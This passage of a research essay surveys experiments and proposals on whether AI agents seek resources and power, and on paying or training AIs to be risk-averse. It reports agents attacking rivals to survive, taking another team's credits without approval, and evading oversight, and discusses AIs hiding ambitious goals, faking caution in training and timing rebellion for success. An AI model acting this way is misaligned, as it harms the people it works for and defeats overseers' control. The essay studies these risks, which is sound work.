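Masumori and Ikegami also put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no way to find more. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and two Gemini 2.5 models attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials.

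These percentages seem to come from only six trials per model, since all of them are multiples of one sixth and the standard deviations also fit six observations. GPT-4o's 83% would then be five attacks in six trials, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%. A model that attacks 30% of the time would have about a 12% chance of never attacking in six trials.

When the researchers added a sentence telling agents they were players in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17%. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that its earlier attacks may have reflected "genuine survival instincts". But a model acting out a survival story might also behave differently when told it was in a game. If GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials before the change and one of six after it, a difference this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

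Another of their experiments makes a general survival instinct less plausible. They told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a poison zone and warned that entering it would kill them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had attacked its neighbour in half of the trials without food, always went into the poison. GPT-4o went in only a third of the time. Gemini's attacks therefore don't show that it would put survival above an assigned task.

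Most AI agents do office work, and *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether they break rules to get it done. In one of its seven tasks, a team is about to run out of cloud credits. The agent can cut usage and request an extension, or it can take credits from another team without the required approval. In another task, the agent can run a job through an account that has a higher quota than its own.

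Ten models did each task three times in each of eight versions, and took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. The table compares five of the versions, with 210 runs each.

| Version of the task | Runs in which agents took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route works | 4 |
| Same, but the prompt says success is critical | 4 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |
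| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless for the task | 1 |

The agents seem to have taken shortcuts because they needed them to finish a task. Blocking the official route made shortcuts about nine times as common, but telling agents that success was critical made no difference. When a shortcut was permitted but useless for the task, agents took it in only one of 210 runs. They should have taken it often if they valued extra resources or access for their own sake.

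The individual runs fit this explanation. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear evidence of a task-related shortcut in 83 of the 86 cases, and in 74 of those the agent had tried the official route first. When GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short, it took exactly 500 from another team. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortage, reported it and left the task unfinished.

Agents also differed greatly in how they responded to a blocked route. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took a shortcut. In a follow-up, the two Gemini models took a shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. Giving them an approved way to report the problem reduced this to 4 runs, as did reminding them of the policy.

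*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested whether agents took more than their tasks required. Seven models worked as system administrators on a Linux machine, doing a total of 2,800 tasks. An AI judge checked for several kinds of power-seeking, including hoarding resources, avoiding oversight and resisting shutdown. The average score for acquiring unneeded resources was 0.87%, with models ranging from zero (Grok 4 Fast) to 3.7% (GPT-5-mini).

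The judge flagged 51 tasks for power-seeking of any kind, and human reviewers agreed with it on 40 of them. Some of the flagged behavior looked more like confusion than power-seeking. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro saw a list of upcoming tasks and started work on them before anyone had told it what they involved.

Power-seeking was more common on longer tasks. The judge found it in 1.0% of tasks that took up to 5 turns and 8.7% of those that took 16 to 20. Azarm and colleagues use the number of turns as a measure of difficulty, so the increase may mean that agents seek more access when they are stuck. But longer tasks also give an agent more chances to do something suspicious. If the short tasks took about 4 turns and the long ones about 18, the rate per turn only roughly doubled. The pattern was clear for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 but not for several other models, including Claude Opus 4.6.

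The researchers also threatened some agents with termination if they passed fewer than 70% of their tests, which put a basic need, permission to run, at risk. The judge flagged power-seeking in 1% of tasks with this threat alone and 2% with no added pressure, so there is no sign that the threat made agents seek more power. Claude Opus 4.6 often checked its pass rate and, if it was below 70%, returned to fix tasks it had failed.

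Shortages may also make agents less honest. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), agents traded goods in a long simulation. When an agent's stock was in the lowest quarter of levels for its run, its odds of sending a misaligned message were 1.58 times as high. When other AI models judged the messages, the estimate fell to between 1.10 and 1.36 and was no longer clearly different from no effect. Even if the link is real, agents may have misled others to get stock or been careless about checking facts.

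### Crowding without greed

Agents that request very little can still interfere with each other. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a "race for compute" between five agents that handle images, text, video, code and voice on one server. Each agent's request is reasonable by itself, but together the requests can overload the server.

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, studied this problem with newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Each of 16 agents has one job to run on either of two servers, and it leaves as soon as the job is done. The larger server has just recovered from an outage, but the status report still lists it as unavailable.

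In the main test, nine agents still had jobs to run and only one round was left. The larger server could take six jobs and the smaller one two, so eight agents could finish. The researchers showed all nine agents a record of a successful request to the larger server. Four of the five models then sent all or nearly all the jobs there, so only about six agents finished and the smaller server stood idle. The fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, sent too many jobs to the smaller server, and about five agents finished.

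If each agent had chosen the larger server at random with 74% probability, an average of 7.4 jobs would have finished. But the agents were copies of the same model with the same information, so they tended to make the same choice. Giving each GPT-6.1 Sol agent a different random number, without saying what it was for, raised the average from 6.0 finished jobs to 7.25. Giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.1.

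In further tests with two of the models, the waste disappeared when only six jobs remained or when agents had another round to try. Abundance therefore eliminated the waste, but greed hadn't caused it. Each agent needed only one place on a server and couldn't take more, so the experiment couldn't have detected hoarding.

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) also found that the effect of competition depends on capacity. In each round, seven agents decided whether to try to use a shared resource, and the system overloaded if too many tried at once. Johnson compared agents that decided by coin flip with agents that used different language models, adapted to results and formed groups.

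When there was room for only one agent, the groups overloaded the system 91.5% of the time, compared with about 26% if each agent had tried at random with a probability of one in seven. When there was room for six, the groups almost never overloaded it, while agents trying at random with a probability of six in seven would have done so about 34% of the time. The groups went from doing worse than random choice to doing better when there was room for about half of the agents.

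This is weak evidence about what language models want. Johnson used very small models, mostly to predict how many agents would try next. Other code turned those predictions into actions and controlled how groups formed. It also set the coin-flippers' odds to match the capacity, which gave them an advantage when capacity was low.

### Why some agents take what they don't need

Agents in *Survival at Any Cost?* often took power they had no use for, while agents in *Instrumental Choices* almost never took a useless shortcut, even with permission. This may be because the studies used different models. The choice of model can make a large difference. In *Survival at Any Cost?*, o4-mini tapped the grid nearly 90 times as often as Claude 3.5 Haiku when resources were plentiful.

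The company that made a model isn't a reliable guide to how it will behave. Gemini models took the most in *Instrumental Choices*, and Gemini 2.0 Flash tapped the grid more than any other model under scarcity. But Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B hardly tapped it, and GPT-5-mini scored highest for acquiring resources in *SysAdmin*. Size doesn't explain the differences either, because some of the larger models in the grid study attacked and others never did.

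Another possible reason is that the tasks in *Instrumental Choices* had a clear end. Once an agent has submitted a report or restored a service, it has no use for extra credits. An agent told to maintain its power or maximize its energy isn't finished until the game ends. If this explanation is right, an agent's instructions largely determine whether it ever has enough.

The explanation fits the results, but none of these studies tests it directly. To do so, researchers would have to give the same models the same surplus and change only whether the goal had an end. The explanation also can't account for everything, since Claude 3.5 Haiku and o4-mini behaved very differently when given the same open-ended prompt.

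### Role-play, short tasks and rare events

A language model may treat an experiment as a story and write what a character in it would do. This is a particular problem for simulations where agents starve or kill each other, because models learn from text that contains many such stories. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tried to avoid it by using ordinary office tasks and realistic files. They found 11 runs in which a model clearly wrote that it might be in a test, and it took the shortcut in only one of them. However, a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

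The experiments are also short. Agents had 13 turns in *Survival at Any Cost?* and up to 25 turns for each of ten tasks in *SysAdmin*. An agent that effectively stops existing when its task ends has no reason to save resources for later. The convergence thesis is mainly about agents that plan far ahead, so low rates of hoarding in short tasks are weak evidence against it. Azarm and colleagues suggest tests that last days or weeks, in which small gains in access could add up.

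High rates don't confirm the thesis either, because it concerns agents whose goals stay the same across situations. Adding a few words about guilt or games to the prompt drastically changed some models' behavior. This suggests that those models either had no fixed goal that more resources would serve or had a goal that depended on how the prompt described the situation. Future agents with more stable goals might behave more consistently, for better or worse.

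Many of the models are also out of date. *Survival at Any Cost?* and the grid study tested models from 2025 or earlier. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which never took a shortcut in *Instrumental Choices*, are older than the versions Ezaki and colleagues used.

Seeing no shortcuts in a few hundred tasks can't rule out rare ones. GPT-5.5 took none in 168 runs, but a model that takes a shortcut in 1.8% of runs would have about a 5% chance of the same result. Over 100 similar tasks, that model would have about an 84% chance of taking at least one.

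## Could agents be designed to stop wanting more?

Developers choose the rewards, training data and instructions that shape an AI, so they have some influence over how much it wants. They could give it a target to reach instead of a quantity to maximize. They could also train it to value each extra unit of resources much less than the last, or find out what it wants and provide whatever takes few resources to supply.

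### Targets and set points

In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" for accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. A satisficing AI accepts any plan that it expects to reach a set threshold. If the threshold is ten paperclips, it could accept a plan to buy a box of them or a plan to build a machine that turns the whole planet into paperclips. The rule doesn't rank the two plans, so the AI may carry out whichever it finds first.

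If the threshold applies to average results, the rule also allows long shots. A plan with a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a million paperclips makes 1,000 on average, so it passes, although it will almost certainly make none.

In 2011 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that a satisficer, an agent that aims only for a good enough result, might turn itself into a maximizer. If its goal is to make at least ten paperclips, becoming an agent that makes as many as it can will very probably achieve it. Telling the satisficer to pick the easiest acceptable plan might not help, since the easiest plan could be to hand the job to a maximizer.

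Jessica Taylor's "quantilizer" (2016) was meant to fix this. It starts from a range of plans that people might come up with, ranks them by how well they serve the goal, and picks one at random from, say, the best 1%. Suppose one in a million of the original plans would be disastrous. Even if all of those are in the top 1%, they make up only one in 10,000 of the plans there. But an AI that made 10,000 such choices would have up to a 63% chance of picking a disastrous plan at least once. It would also rarely find a plan that people wouldn't have found.

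An agent with a set point is as badly off with too much as with too little. Suppose its utility is −(*w* − 5)², where *w* is the number of units it controls. If it had 55 units, like the insatiable agent in the first example, it would want to give 50 away. It wouldn't seize the other agents' 45 units even if it was certain to win.

A set point stops an agent from seeking more resources only if it applies to the resources themselves. A greenhouse program with a set point for temperature isn't penalized for controlling more power, and it could still seek backup generators and guards, like other agents with limited goals. If its penalty is the square of the error, its average penalty equals the square of the average error plus the variance of the temperature. So even when the average temperature exactly matches a set point of 20 degrees, the program can reduce its penalty by making the temperature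 steadier. A set point for resources avoids this problem, but developers then have to define what counts as controlling them, including resources the agent's copies hold on its behalf.

Language models don't reliably hold to a target level. Roland Pihlakas and Sruthi Kuriakose reported in 2025 that models with a target to maintain often did so for a while, then began maximizing without limit and usually didn't recover. The models seemed to understand the target, so clearer instructions may not be enough. Even a design that worked could lose out to rivals that kept acquiring more if selection favoured expansion.

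### How much would it take to buy off an AI?

An AI with diminishing marginal utility from resources may always want more, but it might not risk much to get them. Shulman argued in *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique* that AIs with very different goals would tend to be risk-averse about resources, and that developers could make them more risk-averse. A risk-averse AI would accept a credible offer of cooperation unless it was very likely to win a conflict.

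In 2011, Anna Salamon presented joint work in a conference talk, *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, which MIRI (2014) later released. The talk described a hypothetical new AI with an 80% chance of taking over the universe if it tried to escape. If it failed, people would shut it down. If it cooperated, it would get a reward, shown on the slide as a lollipop.

Whether the AI takes the reward depends on how many resources its goal can use. Salamon considered AIs that want up to *n* copies of some genome. If *n* is small enough that a trillionth of the universe suffices, the AI prefers a guaranteed trillionth to a 10% chance of everything. If *n* is as large as the universe can hold, it prefers the 10% chance, which yields 100 billion times as many copies on average. For even larger *n*, Salamon suggested that an AI might rely entirely on discovering new physics that could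 give it far more resources. Owning twice as much of the universe wouldn't make it twice as good at physics experiments, so it might still be fairly risk-averse.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes training AIs to be risk-averse, whatever their goals turn out to be, and paying them for their work. The AIs could spend the money as they liked, subject to safety checks, and would lose future payments if they rebelled and failed.

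Paying an AI not to seize resources would be too expensive if its utility is linear in resources. If it had a 50% chance of seizing everything, people would have to offer it more than half of everything. Forethought points out that the payment could also help the AI seize the rest, and that the AI might not believe the offer.

A bounded AI is much cheaper to pay. Let its utility be 1 − e^(−*w*/*k*), which is the function from the earlier sections with *k* = 1/α. Seizing an enormous prize then gives it a utility of almost 1, and failing gives it 0. A sure payment *x* is as good as a chance *p* of the prize when 1 − e^(−*x*/*k*) = *p*, so

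*x* = *k* ln(1/(1 − *p*)).

This is 0.69*k* at a 50% chance, 1.6*k* at Salamon's 80%, and 4.6*k* at 99%. If the AI thinks people will pay with probability *q*, the payment has to satisfy *q*(1 − e^(−*x*/*k*)) = *p*, which gives

*x* = *k* ln(*q*/(*q* − *p*)).

There is no solution if *p* is at least *q*, because even an unlimited payment is worth only *q* to the AI. The table uses *k* = $100, as in Forethought's main example.

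| Chance of seizing everything | Linear AI, sure of payment | Bounded AI, sure of payment | Bounded AI, 95% sure | Bounded AI, 51% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% of everything | $11 | $11 | $22 |
| 50% | 50% of everything | $69 | $75 | $393 |
| 90% | 90% of everything | $230 | $294 | No payment is enough |
| 99% | 99% of everything | $461 | No payment is enough | No payment is enough |

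Forethought calculates an offer of about $394 for the case with a 50% chance of success and 51% trust. For an AI that discounts the future by 10% a year, that is worth the same as a permanent wage of about 10 cents a day.

The payment deters rebellion only if the AI could lose it. An agent with this utility function accepts the same gambles however much wealth it already has, as long as that wealth is safe. A lump sum that it would keep after a failed rebellion therefore does not affect its decision, but a wage that it would lose does.

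The same property keeps the AI from becoming more willing to take risks as it gets richer. An agent with logarithmic utility and $1,000 would refuse an even chance of winning $600 or losing $500, but it would accept the bet if it had $1 million. The bounded agent with *k* = $100 would refuse it at either level of wealth.

Developers wouldn't have to set *k* exactly. If *k* were $1 million instead of $100, the offer in Forethought's example would rise from $394 to $3.94 million, or about $1,080 a day, which could still be a low price for a superintelligent worker. But the total could become a problem if the AI ran as many separate copies, each caring only about its own pay. A million copies would cost about $390 billion a year, compared with $39 million if *k* were $100. Forethought suggests deferring some payments or running fewer copies.

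An AI can also be too risk-averse to cooperate. In another of Forethought's examples, an AI can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. With *k* = $100 it cooperates, but with *k* below about $14 it would steal.

### Training an AI to avoid gambles

Developers could describe an AI as risk-averse in the constitution they use in training, or train it on documents that say AIs are risk-averse. They could also train it to make cautious choices in hypothetical gambles, or adjust its internal activity while it runs. Forethought suggests trying all of these, along with two methods that use real payments.

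In Resource Lottery Training, an AI chooses between real gambles, such as $4 for sure or a 50% chance of $10. Developers reward the choice favoured by the utility function they want the AI to have, and let the AI decide how to spend its winnings.

The other method, Payment-Augmented Reinforcement Learning, adds payments to ordinary training tasks. Developers set the payments so that the plan with the highest average reward is also the best plan for an agent with the target utility function. For example, if the reward *R* runs from 0 to 1, they could pay −*k* ln(1 − 0.9*R*). The agent's utility from the payment is then 0.9*R*, which is proportional to the reward. With *k* = $100, a reward of 0.5 would earn about $60 and a reward of 1 would earn about $230.

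Forethought is cautiously optimistic partly because developers can easily grade a choice between gambles. They only have to calculate which option scores highest under the target function, whereas they may struggle to tell whether a million lines of code follow their instructions.

But an AI's choices between small gambles reveal little about how it would treat large ones. Even with *k* = $100, the target AI should take the 50% chance of $10 over the sure $4, just as a linear AI would. With *k* = $1 million, a 50% chance of $1,000 is worth $499.88 to it, compared with $500 to a linear AI. Training on prizes below $1,000 could hardly distinguish the two, so developers would have to offer larger prizes or aim for much more risk aversion than they need.

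Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether caution learned on small gambles carries over to enormous ones. They trained the small open model Qwen3-8B on hypothetical gambles with prizes up to $100, then tested it on gambles with astronomically large stakes. Before training, the model chose the safe "Cooperate" option about 2% of the time. This rose to around 70% after training on worked examples, 52% after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 39% when the researchers adjusted the model's internal activity.

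This is a large change, but Zhang and colleagues don't consider it reliable enough for a failsafe. A model that cooperates 70% of the time has about a 3% chance of cooperating in all of ten independent choices. The gambles were also imaginary, so a model could learn the right answers without being disposed to act on them.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained models with a written character instead of worked gambles. They wrote 12 versions of a first-person description of a risk-averse AI, with *k* = $100. One copy of a model responded to open-ended situations without seeing the description. A second copy, which could see it, calculated how likely it would have been to write the same words, and the first copy learned to match those probabilities. The researchers trained two Qwen and two Gemma models this way, with between 9 and 31 billion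 parameters.

They then changed the format of the test, for example by replacing numerical probabilities with words like "likely". The best character-trained version of each Qwen model made the target choice 90% or 95% of the time on average, compared with 46–57% for models trained directly on the original test. On the Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better. One Gemma model had also become so timid that it refused every gamble it should have accepted in a test of borderline cases.

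The training didn't make the models want less. Their stated inclination to seek wealth barely changed, and their preference for short-term reward rose in all four. This may be fine for safety, since an AI can want great wealth and still refuse to take risks to get it. But risk-averse AIs could keep competing for anything they could get safely.

Some commercial models are already slightly risk-averse. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured the discount a model would accept on a gamble's average value in exchange for a sure payment. For Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the discount rose from about 5% at the lowest stakes to about 15% at $10 million. A 15% discount means accepting $4.25 million instead of a 50% chance of $10 million, whereas the AI in Forethought's main example would accept $69. The researchers don't know why the discount rises, but suggest that the models may be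 reproducing human caution from their training data.

### Satisfying cheap wants

In Redwood Research's proposal to satisfy AI wants that are easy to meet, Alex Mallen compares these wants to hunger. Hunger isn't a moral motive, but it is compatible with being a good person. It becomes dangerous when people have to lie or steal to eat. An AI that wants high scores might likewise be a problem mainly when cheating is the best way to get them.

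Hunger can also make an animal more obedient. A hungry dog works hard for food when its trainer is watching, but it is less helpful when the trainer can't see it or when it has found food elsewhere. Mallen thinks the most important work for AIs, such as safety research, is often too hard for people to check, so an AI doing it is more like the dog its trainer can't see.

To decide how much to give an AI, Mallen suggests an experiment.

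1. Developers choose a typical task and a neutral outcome, such as an average score, that the AI will get if they catch it undermining them.
2. They offer it a choice between a guaranteed payment and a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most, with a 1% chance of the neutral outcome.
3. They adjust the guaranteed payment until the AI is roughly indifferent.
4. They repeat this for other tasks, and then give the AI the matching payment every time it appears to cooperate. They can add a small bonus for good work.

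Suppose an AI is offered a 99% chance of $1,000, the cheap thing it wants most, and a 1% chance of $0, the neutral outcome. A bounded AI with *k* = $100 would be indifferent between this gamble and a guaranteed payment of about $460. For a linear AI, that payment would be $990. If developers raised the top prize to $2,000, the bounded AI's answer would hardly change, but the linear AI's would double. Developers could therefore tell the two apart if both answered honestly. But they can offer only prizes they can afford, so the experiment couldn't reveal a desire that only a much larger prize would satisfy.

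The method also assumes that the AI's wants are separate for each task. If an AI wanted its weights stored permanently, developers couldn't honestly offer this in many different gambles, because the AI would either get it or not. Some wants are also never easy to satisfy, such as a desire to influence the models that do a company's most important work.

Mallen tried the approach on Claude Opus 4.6 after showing it a draft of the proposal. The model had to explain how the Stamp Act contributed to the American Revolution, and it could choose between a $50 donation to charity plus $5 for a good answer, and a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. In one trial it took the donation but doubted that it had stable preferences. In the other it declined to choose, and the summary of its reasoning included "I'm not a reward-seeker that secretly wants a number to go up."

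Mallen reads the remark as a sign that the model thought such wants were unwelcome, but the remark might simply have been true. Two trials couldn't settle that, and Mallen admits that the first was set up wrongly, because the gamble offered nothing worth more than the sure donation. Mallen raised the limit on the gamble from $50 to $60 for the second trial, but 90% of $60 is $54, so a model that only wanted to raise money for charity and expected to earn the $5 bonus would still have preferred the donation.

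### Would an AI believe the offer?

An AI has reasons to doubt a promise of payment. Developers control most of what it sees, and both they and users may have made fake offers before. It might also expect society to change so much that nobody honours old promises.

Forethought mainly proposes paying AIs for real, during training as well as afterwards, so that capable AIs can learn from a long record that the payments are real. Small payments help because a company can make them often and an AI will know that the company can easily afford them. A company could also reserve a communication channel for honest offers, announce its commitments publicly or set up a charitable trust to fulfil AIs' reasonable requests. Some proposals go further and would give AIs legal rights to own property and make contracts.

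Developers could avoid some of this trouble by rewarding an AI with points, which would cost them nothing. But the AI might also care about something else, such as paperclips, and caution about points wouldn't stop it from taking risks to get more paperclips. Almost any goal can use money or computing power, so Forethought expects caution about those resources to limit more of an AI's ambitions.

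### Hidden ambitions and lost effort

Both proposals could fail if an AI hid an ambitious goal. It might make the cautious choices in training and take part in the deals until it had a good chance of seizing power. Forethought replies that risk aversion is a simple trait, so an AI might learn it before it is capable of this kind of deception. In one earlier experiment, 32 examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles. Developers could also pay AIs to reveal their goals. A small payment won't tempt an AI with linear utility, though, so this would work best on the least dangerous AIs.

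Redwood Research relies more on auditing AIs for ambitious goals, which developers need to do anyway. These audits matter because satisfying an AI's easily met wants can leave a harmful ambition to determine its behavior.

A satisfied AI might also stop trying. If a desire for reward keeps it working after its code has failed ten tests, it may give up sooner once it has nearly all the reward it could get. Some people who read Mallen's drafts couldn't see why effort would fall, while others thought it almost certainly would.

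Forethought argues that diminishing marginal utility needn't make an AI lazy, because it describes only which gambles the AI prefers. Rich people may work less for an extra dollar because they value their free time, but developers might be able to train an AI that doesn't mind effort. A cautious AI can also take risks for someone else. For example, hedge funds pay traders in ways that encourage them to gamble with the fund's money, even though most traders are careful with their own.

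Mallen would measure any loss of effort and try to remove it with further training. But this training could change the AI so that what developers had been giving it no longer satisfied it, or so that it no longer worried about losing it. Developers could repeat the experiment and adjust what they give the AI, which would help if it now wanted something else that was easy to provide, but not if nothing easy to provide would satisfy it. Mallen concedes that there may be a basic conflict between satisfying an AI and getting it to work hard, since it may try hard at a task only if success matters a great deal to it.

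Satisfying an AI could also improve its work. If it cuts corners mainly because it wants a high score, guaranteeing that score might leave it free to be helpful. Mallen would consider dropping bonuses for work that people can't check, so that the AI has no reason to make bad work look good.

### Bribes, threats and delay

If developers can buy an AI's cooperation for a few hundred dollars, an outsider might be able to buy it too. Forethought replies that a very risk-averse AI cares more about whether an offer is credible than about its size. If the AI thinks its developers are 51% likely to pay it $394 and an outsider is 50% likely to pay, the outsider can't win it over even by offering the whole universe. Mallen adds that an AI with unsatisfied wants is easier to bribe than one that already has most of what it wants.

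Threats may be harder to resist. The utility function 1 − e^(−*w*/*k*) has an upper bound but no lower bound, so utility falls rapidly if the AI can end up with less than nothing. With *k* = $100, ending up $2,000 below zero has a utility of about −485 million. The AI would give up near-certain riches to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of that outcome. Critics argue that anyone who could credibly threaten it might control the AI. Defenders answer that developers can watch the AI more closely than an outsider can, and could promise to compensate it for reporting threats. But the compensation would have to reduce the harm, and some harms are ones no developer could repair.

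The AI might see its developers as a threat, since they could cut off its pay by mistake or new management could break the agreement. Critics point out that over many years this risk could add up to more than the risk of a single escape attempt. Defenders reply that such an AI cares mostly about its next few hundred dollars. At $10 a day, it would earn $400 in 40 days. If the chance of losing its pay were 1% a year, the risk over those 40 days would be about 0.1%.

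Even so, the deal stops working once an AI becomes powerful enough. In the formula above, an AI that is 95% sure of payment wants $75 when its chance of seizing everything is 50%, and about $455 when that chance is 94%. Once that chance reaches 95%, no payment is enough. Because the price stays low until just before that point, it would give developers little warning.

Critics therefore worry that risk aversion would only postpone rebellion until it was more likely to succeed. A bolder AI might try earlier and fail, which would alert everyone to the danger. But relying on an early rebellion as a warning is risky, because it might succeed. Forethought would use the delay to pay AIs to reveal their goals and help make later AIs safe. Suppose a piece of safety work would lower an AI's chance of seizing everything from 50% to 49%. A linear AI would want almost 2% of everything to do the work,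 but a bounded AI with *k* = $100 would want $1.99.

Developers would still have to recognize good safety work. Forethought suggests auditing samples, having another AI criticize the work, or paying years later, when people can judge it better. If the AI discounts the future by 10% a year, waiting five years would raise the $394 offer to about $633. The AI would also have to trust people to pay it after its work had helped them build AIs that no longer needed payment.

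## Could institutions end the competition or only change its form?

No law, market or treaty can give two insatiable agents everything they want. Institutions can change how agents compete and how much they waste competing, but this depends on who can enforce the rules and whether agents keep benefiting from obeying them.

### From seizure to bidding

In the example of ten agents sharing 100 units of compute, nine want 5 units each and the tenth always wants more. Property rights protect the nine if an agent that takes their compute has to return it and face a penalty. These rights also reduce demand, because the nine no longer need spare units for defence.

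Property rights don't determine who gets the surplus. Suppose two insatiable agents, each with an income of $300, bid for 60 unowned units. The price settles at $10 and each buys 30 units. If both incomes double, the price doubles and each still gets 30. If only one agent's income doubles, that agent gets 40. Each therefore has a reason to keep trying to earn more than the other. Unlike fighting, this competition can benefit others, since the agents may earn the money by doing useful work.

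Markets don't help those who have too little to sell. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, imagine that the energy that supports one person for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, or 120 for a month. If competition pushed wages down to what a digital mind needs, a person doing the same work could buy less than 1% of the energy they need. People who owned power plants would gain from the same competition, so how people fare would depend heavily on what they owned at the start.

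### Sharing a resource without dividing it

Some groups share a resource without splitting it into private property. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political economist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations. She found that the lasting arrangements tended to have clear limits on who could use the resource, rules that users helped write, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that started small and grew with repeated offences.

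One of her cases was the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule from 1517 let villagers graze only as many cows on the shared summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. Neighbours could easily check this by counting cows. But a farmer who wanted more of the shared pasture had a reason to acquire more private hay meadow, so the rule protected the pasture partly by moving the competition to the meadows.

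*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) builds on Ostrom's work to propose a way of governing groups of AI agents. A public rulebook lists what agents may not do and the penalty for each offence. Software checks their actions and messages, and moves offenders from "active" to "warning", "fined" and "suspended". Good behaviour restores their standing. A version with suspension as the only penalty is easier to understand but punishes a small pricing error as heavily as systematic market manipulation.

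People often follow rules out of guilt or concern for their reputation. Pierucci and colleagues don't think AIs reliably have such motives, so they rely on penalties that exceed the most an agent could gain by cheating. If monitors miss some offences, the penalties have to be larger still. If an agent with linear utility can gain 10 units by cheating and monitors catch it a quarter of the time, it will cheat unless the penalty is above 40 units, so no fine will deter it if it has only 30 units to lose.

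Hidden messages between agents would make cheating harder to detect. Agents could also misuse enforcement to harm their rivals, as some did in Ye and Steinhardt's marketing simulation by filing false reports. Both problems were smaller for the villagers Ostrom studied, because a herd of cows is hard to hide and a false report about one is easy to check.

### Taxing status and limiting copies

Robert Frank's proposal to tax positional spending would work, at least in theory, in the earlier model of a status race. Suppose the government taxes every unit spent on position at rate *t* and divides the revenue equally among many agents. Each agent then keeps (1 + *t*)/*s* units for ordinary use instead of 1/*s*. The table uses *s* = 1.

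| Tax rate | Spent on position, income of 10 | Spent on position, income of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 99 |
| 100% | 8 | 98 |
| 400% | 5 | 95 |
| 900% | 0 | 90 |

The tax makes everyone better off, because nobody was gaining a lead anyway. But the rate needed to end the race rises with income, and is 9,900% at an income of 100 units. The government also has to recognize positional spending, which is hard when a company might buy chips to overtake a rival and then use them to design medicines. Agents that care about status may also switch to whatever the tax doesn't cover.

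Because of selection, institutions would need to limit copying. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a machine that turns garden waste into a baby every few minutes. They expect societies with such a machine to restrict reproduction, perhaps by issuing permits or requiring parents to set aside enough money to support each child. If people could duplicate themselves, the copies might have to share one vote. Otherwise, someone who doubled their copies every day could outvote a town of 1,000 people by the tenth day.

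Such rules would stop agents from using copies to win elections or exhaust a welfare budget. But an agent can expand without copying itself, by saving more than others and buying hardware. The expanders in the earlier growth example would still overtake everyone else unless another rule, such as a yearly levy, slowed them. Permits to copy would also be valuable, so agents would compete for them.

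### Dividing the future in advance

Two rivals can both get nearly everything they want if a small share of the resources is enough to nearly satisfy one of them. Suppose a bounded agent, which gets utility 1 − e^(−0.1*w*) from resources *w*, and a linear agent have even chances in a winner-takes-all contest. Each can expect about 50% of its best possible outcome. The table shows what they get if the bounded agent takes a small, secure share instead.

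| Total units | Bounded agent's share | Bounded agent gets | Linear agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 86% of its best outcome | 80% of its best outcome |
| 1,000 | 50 | 99.3% | 95% |
| 1 million | 100 | 99.995% | 99.99% |

Abundance doesn't satisfy the linear agent, but it makes a settlement much less costly for both.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest a similar division between people and digital minds that get far more well-being from each unit of resources. If people received 0.01% of future resources and these minds received the rest, the result would be about 99.99% as good as possible for someone who wants the greatest total well-being. They think it might also be more than 90% as good for ordinary people as having everything, because future resources would be so large. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives an example in which people with common-sense ideals get the Milky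 Way and people who want the greatest total well-being get every other reachable galaxy.

Agents have more reason to accept such a deal before they know who will be strongest. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues that agents with different values may each expect to gain more by compromising than by fighting for everything. In the example with a million units, suppose the bounded agent has a 30% chance of winning. It would prefer any secure share above 3.6 units to the contest, and the linear agent would rather give up any amount below 300,000 units than fight. But once the linear agent is certain that it could win without losing anything, it has no selfish reason to share.

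The deal therefore has to hold even when one side becomes stronger. The bounded agent's small share helps, because seizing those 100 units would increase the linear agent's holdings by only about 0.01%. The linear agent wouldn't try if it thought it had more than a one-in-10,000 chance of failing and losing everything. Even unreliable enforcement could protect a share that small, though not from an agent that was almost certain to win.

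People's wants may also change as they get richer. Forethought notes that someone who has satisfied their everyday wants may turn to whichever want diminishes most slowly as it is met. A person who would be happy with one planet today might want a thousand once they own it.

### Why two insatiable agents gain less

If two agents with linear utility want the same resource for incompatible purposes, no division can satisfy both, because their shares always add up to 100 percent. Both still gain by avoiding the losses from a fight, but a small concession by one can't leave the other almost satisfied.

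Similar values can make trade harder. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob both care about worship but follow different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob have less to offer each other than either has to offer Claudia, because no act of worship honours both gods.

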